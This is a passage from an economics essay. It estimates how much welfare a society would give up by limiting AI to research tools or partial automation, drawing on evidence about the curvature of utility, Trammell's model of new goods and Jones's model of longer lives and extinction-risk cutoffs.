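This probably overstates the loss from waiting. The calculation moves the whole growth path forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. By the same method, an economy that grew at 2% without any AI would show a gain of about 20% of a year's output. The monthly figure also doesn't hold for long delays. At 5% a month, a 20-year delay would lose 12 years of output, but Sytsma estimates that having no agents before 2045 would lose at most 2.8 years.

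### How little the tools do

Tool World's output in 2045 is only 3% higher than it would be with no AI, because tools have no direct role in the production function. They help researchers, who make up about 0.5% of the workforce at the start, and everyone else benefits only through the resulting ideas. An AI system that drove a truck or let a doctor see twice as many patients would add nothing to output in this model.

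Tool World is much narrower than broad partial automation. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating cognitive work adds 19% to output even with a σ of 0.3, about six times as much as the tools in Tool World add. The most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues adds 32% by 2030. Tool World is also narrower than Tegmark's proposal, which includes self-driving cars that would do the work of human drivers. The RAND results don't refute his claim that tools could deliver most of the benefits, because the model excludes most of those benefits by assumption.

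Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes and expects the real outcome to lie between them. He also describes Tool World as a continuation of AI's path in 2025. That description is now out of date, because companies use agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Reaching Tool World would now require a society to withdraw systems it already has.

### Welfare in 2045

The utility function used earlier gives a better idea of what people in Tool World would miss. If consumption rises in line with output and population stays the same, consumption grows from 1 in 2025 to 1.49 in Tool World by 2045 and, using the average ratio of 3.55, to 5.28 in Agent World.

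At γ = 2, a person's utility for the year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6.33 in Tool World and 6.81 in Agent World, so agents raise welfare in 2045 by about 8%. Under logarithmic utility, the figures are 6.40 and 7.66, a gain of 20%. Including the model's population growth would raise the first gain to 9% and leave the second at about 20%.

Even these gains are too high for a typical run, because they treat average output as certain. At the median growth rate of 4.6%, agents raise welfare by about 4% at γ = 2 and 8% under logarithmic utility. The runs with extremely high output add a lot to average output but very little to average welfare if utility has an upper limit.

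The gain from agents also shrinks if the alternative is a more productive form of partial automation than Tool World. The next table replaces Tool World with several of the level gains calculated earlier. It assumes that each gain arrives in full by 2045, that growth otherwise continues at the no-AI rate, and that Agent World's output is still 3.68 times the no-AI level.

| Alternative to agents | Output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | Extra welfare from agents, γ = 2 | Extra welfare from agents, logarithmic utility |
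|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 1.03 | 8% | 20% |
| All cognitive work, σ = 0.3 | 1.19 | 6% | 17% |
| All cognitive work, σ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 13% |
| All remote work, Epoch AI, σ = 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 9% |
| 95% of tasks, σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | under 0.1% | under 1% |

If machines could take over 95% of tasks by 2045, people would be almost exactly as well off that year as in the average Agent World. That condition is very demanding, and the middle rows are more relevant to deciding where to stop.

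Those rows raise a difficulty for advocates of tool AI, because a single system that could do all cognitive work would be AGI by Tegmark's definition, and he would not allow it until its developers had proved it safe. Aguirre suggests that people could instead combine many limited systems into a larger one that is general and capable but still under their control. If this works, a society could automate most cognitive work without AGI, and the loss at γ = 2 would be a few percent of welfare in 2045. Otherwise, people would still do much more of that work, and the loss would be closer to the 8% in the first row.

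All these figures are for a single year, and Agent World is still growing quickly when the simulations end. At γ = 2, further growth can't add much, because utility can never rise more than 11% above its 2045 level in Tool World. Under logarithmic utility, the gap between the two worlds keeps widening as long as their growth rates differ. If growth stayed at 5.8% with agents and 2.0% without them forever, Jones's method would give a risk cutoff of 3.6% at γ = 2 and 21% under logarithmic utility.

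## How fast marginal utility falls in practice

At γ = 2, a society that stops after a 3.6-fold rise in consumption gets 72% of the welfare that infinite consumption could add. At γ = 1.2, it gets 23%. Both values are within the range of published estimates, which runs from below 1 to well above 3. Economists have measured γ for decades, mostly to set discount rates or to decide how much a dollar should count when it goes to a poor person.

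### Choices under risk

People whose marginal utility falls quickly dislike gambles, because the consumption they might win is worth less to them than the consumption they might lose. With logarithmic utility, someone facing a coin toss between a consumption of 100 and 50 would accept a certain 71 instead. That figure falls to 67 at γ = 2, 63 at γ = 3 and 54 at γ = 10, only 4 more than they would have after losing the toss.

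Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how spending moves with the returns on assets. The average estimate is 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Publication bias inflates both figures about sevenfold, because researchers and journals tend to drop results that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign. After correction, the average is about 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The version published in 2025 as *Relative Risk Aversion* also finds that economists' models assume more risk aversion than the estimates support, most commonly a value of 10.

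The finance studies focus on asset prices. Stocks have earned far more than bonds over the long run, and a simple model can explain this only if investors are extremely risk-averse. But the model may be leaving something out, so these high estimates of risk aversion are weak evidence about how much welfare people get from consumption.

### Saving and interest rates

When interest rates rise, people have a reason to spend less now and more later. The faster marginal utility falls, the less willing they are to let their consumption vary from year to year. In the standard model, a one-point rise in the interest rate raises annual consumption growth by 1/γ points, which is one point under logarithmic utility and a third of a point at γ = 3.

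An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek, which Elminejad and colleagues cite, estimates the average response at about a third of a point after correcting for bias. That implies a γ of 3. Elminejad and colleagues therefore warn against treating their own corrected estimate of 1 for risk aversion as evidence for logarithmic utility.

A weak response to interest rates can have other causes, though. People who can't borrow, or who pay no attention to interest rates, will barely react however slowly their marginal utility falls. Averaging the responses also gives a lower γ than averaging the values of γ they imply. If half of all studies found a response of 0.2 points and half found 1 point, the average response of 0.6 points would imply a γ of 1.7, but the two implied values of γ, 5 and 1, would average 3.

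### Taxes and attitudes to inequality

Income taxes reveal γ if governments try to make every taxpayer give up the same amount of utility. Suppose someone who earns $50,000 pays 10% in tax. Under logarithmic utility, someone who earns $100,000 makes an equal sacrifice by also paying 10%. At γ = 2, the richer person has to pay 18%. The general formula is

γ = log(1 − marginal tax rate)/log(1 − average tax rate)

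If taxes are set to impose equal sacrifice, an average tax rate of 20% and a marginal rate of 30% imply a γ of 1.6. But governments also set taxes to win votes and to avoid discouraging work, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption of equal sacrifice.

*New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) combined this method with three others, based on saving, insurance and the demand for particular goods. The four methods gave statistically similar answers, with a central estimate of 1.5 and a confidence interval that excludes 1. A 2015 draft, *Non-Identical Quadruplets*, used life satisfaction instead of insurance and also estimated 1.5. This agreement is reassuring, but it comes from one country, and imprecise estimates can be statistically similar while implying quite different losses from stopping at partial automation.

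Other researchers ask people directly how much inequality they would tolerate. In "leaky bucket" questions, respondents say how much of the money taken from a rich person they would allow to be lost on the way to a poor one. If the rich person has twice the income, someone who cares only about total utility would accept a loss of up to half the money at γ = 1 and three quarters at γ = 2. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) asked a representative sample of Finns a leaky bucket question, and the answers implied a γ of about 0.5. They also asked which distribution of wages people preferred, and those answers implied a γ above 3. Because two questions in the same survey gave such different results, this method adds little to the others.

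### Life satisfaction and income

Surveys of life satisfaction come closest to measuring welfare itself. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008) used six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that each step on the answer scale represents the same amount of utility, and estimated γ, which measures how quickly the gain from extra income shrinks. Their estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34 across the six surveys, with a combined estimate of 1.26.

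Researchers have disagreed about whether happiness stops rising at high incomes. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analyzed about 450,000 responses from Americans and found that people's evaluation of their lives kept rising with the logarithm of income, but that their day-to-day mood stopped improving at around $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found that mood kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond that level. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalyzed the data together and reported in 2023 that mood levels off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth or so of people, but keeps rising for most others.

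A steady rise in survey scores with the logarithm of income looks like evidence for γ = 1 and against a ceiling on utility, but the survey scale itself has a maximum. Suppose the average person gives a score of 7 out of 10 and each doubling of income adds 0.3 points. The average would reach 10 only after ten doublings, when incomes were about a thousand times higher. The maximum therefore hardly matters within the range of incomes that surveys cover. At incomes high enough for it to matter, an average stuck at 10 would show only that respondents could not give a higher score.

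The steps on the satisfaction scale may also be unequal, and the same answers would fit γ = 2 if the higher steps were worth less. In this example, satisfaction rises by one point when income rises tenfold, so at γ = 2 the step from 8 to 9 would be worth only a tenth of the step from 7 to 8. Few people would describe their own answers that way. Higher steps could plausibly be worth somewhat less, but a drop that large is hard to believe, which is a reason to think γ is below 2.

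These surveys may still overstate how much a general rise in income would increase welfare. Average happiness in the United States has hardly changed since the early 1970s, although income per person has roughly doubled. If people judge their lives partly by comparison with their neighbors, they gain less when everyone gets richer at once, as might happen with AI. Alternatively, people may now need a better life than their grandparents did to rate it an 8. We can't tell these two explanations apart from survey scores alone.

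### What governments assume

Some governments have adopted a value of γ for cost-benefit analysis. One reason to do so is that standard analysis counts every dollar equally, so it understates the effects of policies on poorer people, to whom a dollar is worth more (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, 2025).

The British Treasury's guidance uses an elasticity of 1.3 to weight gains to rich and poor, based on the life-satisfaction estimate, but uses 1 to set the discount rate. US guidance issued in 2023 recommended 1.4 for weighting. At that value, a dollar for someone with half the median income counts as much as $2.64 for someone with the median income. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 180 experts on discounting, whose average answer was 1.35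 and median answer was 1.

All of these values are below 2, so a γ of 2 would be unusually high by the standards of public policy. They are not independent evidence, though, because officials and experts read the same studies.

### A test from the value of life

Jones's utility function also predicts how much more people will pay for safety as they grow richer. A year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in units of consumption. When consumption rises by 1%, utility rises by 1/v% and marginal utility falls by γ%, so the value of the year rises by

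γ + 1/v(c) percent

With v = 6, this elasticity is about 1.2 under logarithmic utility, 1.7 at γ = 1.5 and 2.2 at γ = 2. If the number of years people have left stays the same, the value of a statistical life should rise at the same rate.

The result also holds beyond Jones's function. *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations* (Hammitt 2017) shows that in the standard model of safety choices, the elasticity must exceed a person's risk aversion at every level of wealth. Estimates of the elasticity therefore put an upper limit on γ, at least in that model.

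Most of the estimates are low. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) used 953 estimates from 68 studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. It found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere. Their 2018 paper, *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. The average elasticity was close to 1 for all countries and 0.55 for the richer ones.

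Studies that follow a country over time find much higher elasticities. *Changes in the Value of Life* (Costa and Kahn, 2004) estimates 1.5 to 1.7 for the United States between 1940 and 1980. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) studies Taiwan from 1982 to 1997, when the value of a statistical life rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60% and GDP per person more than doubled. Comparing these increases directly gives an elasticity of 2 to 5.

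The next table shows the γ that each estimate implies in Jones's function, which is the estimate minus 1/v, with v = 6. This conversion does not appear in the sources.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Masterman, US workers | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Viscusi and Masterman, workers elsewhere | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, surveys in richer countries | 0.55 | 0.4 |
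| Costa and Kahn, United States over time | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan over time, direct comparison | 2 to 5 | 1.8 to 4.8 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan, correcting for job choice | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The two Taiwanese results come from the same workers. As people move into safer jobs, the observed trade-off between pay and danger changes along with their incomes, so the direct comparison mixes the effect of safer jobs with the effect of income. Hammitt and colleagues separate the two by estimating each worker's value of life in each year and then relating it to household income and other characteristics. They point out that the American result for 1940 to 1980 has the same weakness.

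Even so, the comparisons over time are closer to what AI might do, which is to make a whole society richer. A person who earns more than a neighbor today still shares the neighbor's hospitals, roads and expectations about safety. If those change as a country grows, comparisons between people at one moment will miss part of the effect.

The low estimates are also hard to reconcile with other behavior. An elasticity of 0.6 is too low even for logarithmic utility, and most measures of risk aversion are at least 1. Hammitt and colleagues say the upper limit need not hold if people can vary their working hours, which could explain the conflict. Publication bias doesn't explain it, because correcting for that bias lowers the US elasticity further, from 0.72 to 0.52.

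Jones's function gives a further reason to doubt γ = 2, at least for people poorer than the average American. If the utility of death is set at zero, γ = 2 implies that life is worth living only when consumption is above one seventh of today's US average, or about $5,700 a year. The threshold is about $11,000 at γ = 3 and about $100 under logarithmic utility. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 and plainly want to go on living. Viscusi and Masterman's data include workers in India and Pakistan who receive extra pay for dangerous jobs.

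Overall, the value-of-life evidence favors a γ near 1 over a γ of 2. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use an elasticity of 1 and to test 0.5 for richer countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. If the elasticity were exactly 1 at every income, a year of life would be worth six years of consumption however rich people became. Utility would then be proportional to the sixth root of consumption (a γ of 0.83) and would have no upper limit. Jones's finding that richer people become more cautious about extinction depends on an elasticity above 1.

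### One number for three jobs

In Jones's calculations, γ determines how people weigh a gamble, how much a gain counts when it goes to a later and richer generation, and how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. A single number can do all of this only if people maximize the expected sum of their utility over time and society adds up everyone's utility. The corrected estimates are about 1 for risk in economics and about 3 for saving, so it is doubtful that a single γ describes how people behave.

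Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the estimates measure different things. People may dislike uncertainty itself, save steadily out of habit, or support progressive taxes because they think large inequalities are unfair. Each of these would push an estimate away from the rate at which marginal utility falls.

The share of welfare a society gives up by stopping depends on how much better life is at one level of consumption than at another. Life satisfaction data are the most direct evidence on this, despite the problems with survey scales. Data on risk or saving are evidence only if falling marginal utility is the main reason for people's choices. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that there is no objective way to compare well-being between people. Every method needs strong assumptions, so weighting one person's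 dollars against another's requires judgment.

Values of γ between about 1.2 and 1.5 have the best support for comparing levels of welfare. This range includes the life-satisfaction estimate, the combined British estimate and the official weights. A γ of 2 is possible, particularly if saving behavior is a better guide than surveys, but it is toward the high end, and near-logarithmic utility (γ close to 1) is at least as easy to defend.

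The next table applies this range to a society that stops after a 3.6-fold gain, which is what automating 95% of tasks produces when σ is 0.3 and nobody changes jobs. The final columns use Jones's formula for an immediate singularity and assume 2% growth without one.

| γ | Share of the gain from infinite consumption | Share of the gain from a hundredfold rise | Risk cutoff from today | Risk cutoff after the 3.6-fold gain |
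|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 23% | 38% | 38% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 53% | 17% | 9% |
| 2 | 72% | 73% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 nearly doubles the share of welfare lost by stopping at partial automation, from 28% to 53%, and more than quadruples the extinction risk worth taking to go further. At that point, a planner would accept a 5% risk if γ were 1.5 but not if it were 2. Being confident that γ is above 1 is therefore not enough to be confident that the loss from stopping is small.

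### Beyond observed incomes

All these estimates come from people with incomes at or near today's levels. Jones notes that US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and that US living standards are about 50 times those in the least developed countries. Economists can therefore compare lives across a wide range of incomes below the current American average, but no society has ever had average consumption ten times above it.

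Some individuals do consume that much. But rich people today can buy other people's time, houses in the best locations and higher status than their neighbors, which a whole society can't do at once. Their experience could overstate the benefit of a general tenfold rise in consumption, and it is an even weaker guide to a hundredfold one.

Extending an estimate far beyond its data can give absurd results. US agencies typically assume that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.4% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) describes such figures as well supported in the United States but apparently nonsensical for much poorer populations. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone who consumes a hundredth of the US average would value a year of life at 60 years of their own consumption. It also fails for very rich people.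 Above 36 times today's average consumption, a year of life would be worth less than the consumption in it, although people would presumably give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume anything.

The curvature γ may also fall as people get richer. Viscusi and Masterman find an income elasticity of 2.58 near the bottom of the range of values of life and 0.35 near the top. But they find no significant effect when they test directly whether the elasticity varies with income, and the pattern could come from other differences between the populations.

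If γ is 1 until consumption has risen tenfold and 2 after that, utility has a ceiling, and a 3.6-fold rise in consumption provides 39% of the maximum possible gain in utility. If γ is instead 2 for the first tenfold rise and 1 afterwards, utility has no ceiling, yet the same 3.6-fold rise provides 53% of the utility gain from a thousandfold rise. With logarithmic utility throughout, it would provide only 19% of the gain from a thousandfold rise.

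Jones's results for a singularity depend on whether utility has a ceiling, which in turn depends on how people would live at incomes that nobody can study. The loss from giving up a tenfold or hundredfold rise in income depends more on γ over the next few doublings. Current estimates of γ are a reasonable guide to the first doubling or two, when the average person would live somewhat like today's affluent households. Beyond a tenfold rise, they are closer to assumptions, particularly if the extra income came with new kinds of goods that today's rich can't buy.

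## If growth brings new kinds of goods

All the calculations so far treat consumption as a single quantity, so someone who becomes ten times richer gets ten times as much of it. But much of what people buy today did not exist in 1800 at any price, and an explosion in research might produce many more new goods. The economist Philip Trammell argues that new goods raise the utility ceiling. If he is right, a society close to today's ceiling could still have a great deal to gain.

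### A society with only horses

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find, as economists do today, that welfare rises with consumption but only toward an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American seems to live better than anyone could with unlimited horses and nothing else. If both societies were measured on one scale of consumption, the American's consumption would have to be more than infinite.

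Trammell gives everyone in the society a million horses, so that nobody gains in rank and gets to enjoy feeling like Genghis Khan. His intuition is that the American is still better off. In *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Pethokoukis quotes a real case that Trammell and Jones now use. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

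Many economists would blame the inflation figures, which overstate inflation and understate consumption growth if statisticians ignore the benefits of new products. William Nordhaus proposed correcting for this by finding the income at which people would be as happy without the new product as they are with it. This works for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, because two ordinary loaves would do as well. It fails for a smartphone in the horse society if no number of horses would make up for not having one. In that case, the income Nordhaus's method requires doesn't exist, and even an accurate inflation figure can't express the smartphone's value in horses.

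### A ceiling that rises with the range of goods

Trammell's model has L distinct goods, all with the same price. A person with total consumption C spreads it evenly and gets C/L of each. Each good has its own ceiling, and the person's utility is the sum over all the goods:

U = L × (1 − (C/L)^(1−γ))/(γ−1)

As C grows without limit, utility approaches L/(γ−1). More of the same goods brings people closer to this ceiling, while new goods raise it by increasing L. The fixed-ceiling function used so far is the special case in which L never changes.

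At γ = 2, the formula becomes U = L(1 − L/C).

| Total consumption | Utility with L = 1 | Utility with L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.80 |
| Infinite | 1 | 2 |

With one good, doubling consumption from 10 to 20 raises utility by only 0.05, and even infinite consumption would raise it by only 0.10. Adding a second good raises utility by 0.70 with no increase in total consumption. The formula holds only if C is at least 2L, since a poorer person would be better off skipping some goods and buying more of the others.

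This result depends on how easily goods replace one another. The usual growth models with new products, which go back to Paul Romer (1990), treat goods as close substitutes. In one version that Trammell describes, someone with access to half the goods can make up for the missing half by spending twice as much. In his own model, the elasticity of substitution between goods is 1/γ, which is below 1 whenever utility has a ceiling, so no quantity of the old goods can replace a missing one. Trammell accepts that some real goods are close substitutes and others are not. L should therefore count only products that differ enough from existing ones to do something new for people, so a streaming service that replaces DVDs might barely change L.

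In the model, if people's utility from each good is limited, the ceiling on utility rises when new goods arrive that are poor substitutes for old ones. The model can't establish how many such goods remain to be invented, or whether they will matter as much as the ones people already have.

### What interest rates reveal

Trammell suggests estimating the growth of L from interest rates. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them, so interest has to compensate them for waiting. New goods reduce the compensation they need. If consumption and the range of goods both double, people have the same amount of each good as before, and an extra dollar is worth just as much. The interest rate in the model is

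r = ρ + γ(g_C − g_L)

where ρ is people's impatience, g_C is growth in consumption and g_L is growth in the range of goods.

Suppose, for illustration, that the interest rate is 3%, impatience is 1% and consumption grows at 2%. An economist who ignored new goods would conclude that γ is 1. But if γ is 2, the same figures imply that the range of goods grows by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. The method requires a value of γ from some other source, such as people's attitudes to risk.

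Trammell thinks this could explain a long-standing puzzle in finance. Investors' caution about stocks suggests a high γ, but their willingness to save for a richer future at modest interest rates suggests a low one. Both behaviors could make sense if a windfall today would buy more of the same things, while money saved for later will buy things that don't exist yet. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon 2019) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which new groups of products make future spending more valuable, encourage saving and lower the interest rate on safe assets.

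The model explains less of the disagreement over γ than this suggests. In economics, the corrected estimates are about 1 for risk and about 3 for saving, which is the opposite of the gap Trammell's explanation predicts. The saving studies measure how consumption growth responds to changes in interest rates, and in his equation that response is still 1/γ as long as the pace of invention stays the same. New goods could therefore explain why average interest and growth rates seem to imply a low γ, but not why the saving studies find a higher γ than the economics studies of risk.

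Other changes could also keep future dollars valuable. Trammell mentions that people might compete with increasingly rich neighbors or develop expensive habits. Either would fit the same interest rates without any rise in the ceiling, so interest rates alone can't show that new goods have made life better.

In a comment on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, Trammell judged that new goods have considerably slowed the fall in the marginal utility of money but have not reversed it. He expects it to fall during an acceleration in growth caused by AI too.

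### Has the ceiling risen since 1940?

A more direct test combines interest rates with the value of a statistical life. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, start from the fact that this value equals a person's remaining lifetime utility divided by the marginal utility of spending. Interest rates show how fast marginal utility falls, so the growth of lifetime utility is

growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate

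Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. Assuming impatience of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold in total. A second estimate of the value of life gives a fivefold rise. Under a utility function with a fixed ceiling, the growth of consumption gives only a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have lifted the ceiling.

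The timing fits this interpretation badly. In the sevenfold series, lifetime utility rises almost ninefold by 1980 and then falls by about a fifth, during the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The fall could easily be an error, because each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers annual welfare growth by a point. Trammell and Jones use the US Treasury bill rate plus one point. With the Treasury bill rate alone, the fall of 0.5% a year after 1980 would become a rise of 0.5% a year. With four points added instead of one, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940.

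The measure also includes many things other than new goods, such as longer lives, political freedom and the climate. Trammell and Jones note that people may simply have become more averse to death, for instance because fewer of them expect to go to heaven. The flat trend in average American happiness doesn't clearly support the new-goods view either. It is still hard to believe that people in a much richer society limited to the goods of 1940 would live as well as people do now. But the data don't show how much the ceiling has risen, and they are a poor basis for predicting how much AI would raise it.

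### Why measured growth can mislead

New goods also weaken the link between welfare and gross domestic product (GDP). Real GDP growth is the average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by spending on each. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of an economy that produces only food, 5% more of it each year. Someone then invents string quartets, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. As people tire of extra food, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls toward 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music too, but their measured GDP ends up lower.

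*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that the same thing can happen after full automation. In its example, an economy starts with one good and grows at 2% a year. Each doubling of this good adds the same amount of utility. Full automation then raises productivity growth to 30% a year and makes possible a second good, which people never tire of. For 14 years, they put all their extra capacity into the second good. Productivity at making it then stops improving, while productivity at making the first good grows by 100% a year. By then the first good makes up only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 1.5% a year.

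Without the second good, GDP would have grown by 100% a year, yet people would have been much worse off. In year 14 of the example, utility is 66 with the second good and would be 4.2 without it, and the gap never closes.

Trammell's most extreme example has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free and unlimited at its own date. People keep moving their spending to goods that are still scarce, so measured growth stays constant. Utility depends on how many goods have become abundant, so it rises by the same amount each year and never reaches a singularity, even though the output of each good does.

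Steady GDP growth is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the ceiling is rising. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) proposes a theory in which a constant number of new goods each year is enough to produce steady measured growth, even though the variety of goods does not grow exponentially. If inventors add 1% of today's range every year, the range doubles in a century, whereas compound growth of 1% a year would multiply it by 2.7.

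GDP is a good guide for comparing countries at one moment, because people in all of them can buy roughly the same kinds of goods. It is a much worse guide for choosing between technological futures in which people would invent different things. Partial automation that multiplied measured output by 3.6 and brought many new goods could leave people better off than faster growth that mostly supplied more of the existing goods.

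Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen, but he sees a 50% chance that measured growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate. One reason is new goods, and another is that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, might permanently limit GDP. But he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed full automation's boost to measured growth.

### What the choice depends on

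Trammell's model fits into the earlier calculations once it uses the same units. Let c be consumption and L the range of goods, both equal to 1 today. At γ = 2, with Jones's value of life, utility for a year is

u = 7L − L²/c

With L = 1, this is the familiar 7 − 1/c. The next table uses it to compare a 3.6-fold rise in consumption under partial automation with an immediate singularity that gives people unlimited amounts of every good. It assumes that any new goods arrive at once, that the range of goods then stays constant, and that consumption grows at 2% a year after partial automation. Neither Trammell nor Jones makes this comparison.

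| Range after partial automation | Range after full automation | Share of the welfare gain captured by stopping | Risk cutoff after partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 42% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 16% | 35% |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 51% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 86% | 3.0% |

If full automation widens the range of goods by only a tenth and partial automation doesn't widen it at all, the share of the gains that partial automation captures falls from 72% to 42%, and the extinction risk worth taking to reach full automation rises more than fivefold. But if both bring the same new goods, stopping at partial automation loses little. So the fixed-ceiling figures understate the loss only to the extent that full automation would add goods that partial automation wouldn't.

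The results are this sensitive because the model treats every good as equally important. Everything people can buy today, including food and housing, is worth at most 7 units a year, so a tenth more goods can add up to 0.7 units, about as much as multiplying consumption by 3.6. The new goods would add much less if they were mostly better entertainment. Unlike the shares from the earlier formula, these shares depend on Jones's estimate of the value of life, because a new good adds utility of its own rather than closing part of a fixed gap.

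Jones and Tonetti's estimates of the gain from partial automation can't be used to measure how many new goods a society would miss by stopping there, because Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. In the comments on his 2025 post, Trammell argued that the advances behind full automation would probably also change which products people invent. Jess Riedel replied by asking what people could never produce without full automation, however long their economy grew, and could think only of contrived cases such as human paintings of a fully automated world.

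If Riedel is right, stopping mainly delays new goods. At the illustrative rate of 1% a year, ordinary invention would widen the range of goods by half in about 40 years. The delay still reduces welfare, because at Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, a benefit 40 years away counts for only 45% of its full value. AI that helped researchers without replacing them could shorten the wait, even if it did little to raise output in the meantime.

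New goods also change how cautious people become as they grow richer. In the same units, the value of a year of life is 7c/L − 1 years of consumption. This rises from 6 to 13 if consumption doubles and the range of goods stays the same, but stays at 6 if both double. In the second case, people have more to lose by dying, but they also have better uses for their money, so they are no more willing than before to give up a share of their consumption for safety.

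Jones's planner stopped running AI once a year of life was worth ten years of consumption. If AI widened the range of goods as fast as it raised consumption, a year of life would never reach that value, and the planner would keep running AI at a 1% risk of extinction every year.

Trammell told Epoch AI in 2025 that AI might supply so much of what people already have that they turn to safety, or it might bring products so enjoyable that they accept more danger to get them. He hopes for the first in the near term because he cares about the distant future and wants humanity to reach it. In his earlier talk, he suggested that people who share this concern might want to slow the introduction of new products for a while, although those products are the main source of long-run welfare gains in his model.

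## If the main benefit is longer life

AI might lengthen people's lives, in addition to the improvements that new goods would bring. When Jones adds medical progress to his model, the extinction risk worth taking rises far more than when he replaces 10% growth with infinite consumption. A society that stopped at partial automation could therefore lose a great deal of welfare even if its members had little use for more money. The size of the loss depends on whether longer lives require the most general systems.

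### Why extra years keep their value

At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption raises the utility of a year of life by only 1 unit, from 6 to 7, whereas an additional year adds at least 6. Jones sums utility over time, so apart from discounting, a tenth additional year is worth as much as the first.

Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk. In his first model, a person's chance of surviving for T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction from AI and m is the yearly risk of dying from anything else. Survival depends only on the sum of the two, so if AI adds one percentage point to δ and takes one point off m, people are as likely to survive as before, and any rise in consumption makes them better off.

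Without AI, 1% of people die each year in the fuller model, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones supposes that AI halves this rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows how the risk cutoffs change.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
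| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of the increase comes from lower mortality rather than higher consumption. The effective discount rate includes the risk of dying, so halving mortality lowers it from 2% to 1.5%. The future then counts as much as 67 undiscounted years instead of 50. A planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction for that change alone, because three quarters of 67 is 50. By Jones's method with γ = 2, halving mortality with ordinary 2% growth would justify a 26% risk, and adding an immediate singularity raises this only to 30%.

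Jones's model gives everyone the same risk of dying at every age, so halving mortality doubles life expectancy. In reality, an adult's risk roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would make a 70-year-old about as safe as a 62-year-old is today and add only about eight years to life. To double life expectancy, medicine would have to slow or reverse aging. If AI raised life expectancy by only 10%, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to 11%.

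### Patience and the birth rate

A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk when AI brings no medical gains, but Jones finds that such a planner accepts more when AI lengthens lives. He lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The two rates differ, again, because AI halves mortality. At these rates, the future has a total weight of about 180 years without AI and 2,000 with it. The singularity cutoff is then 91% at both γ = 2 and γ = 3.

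Births account for part of this result. Jones keeps the number of births proportional to the population, so lower mortality permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. After a thousand years, the population is about 150 times larger than it would have been, and a utilitarian planner counts the welfare of all those people.

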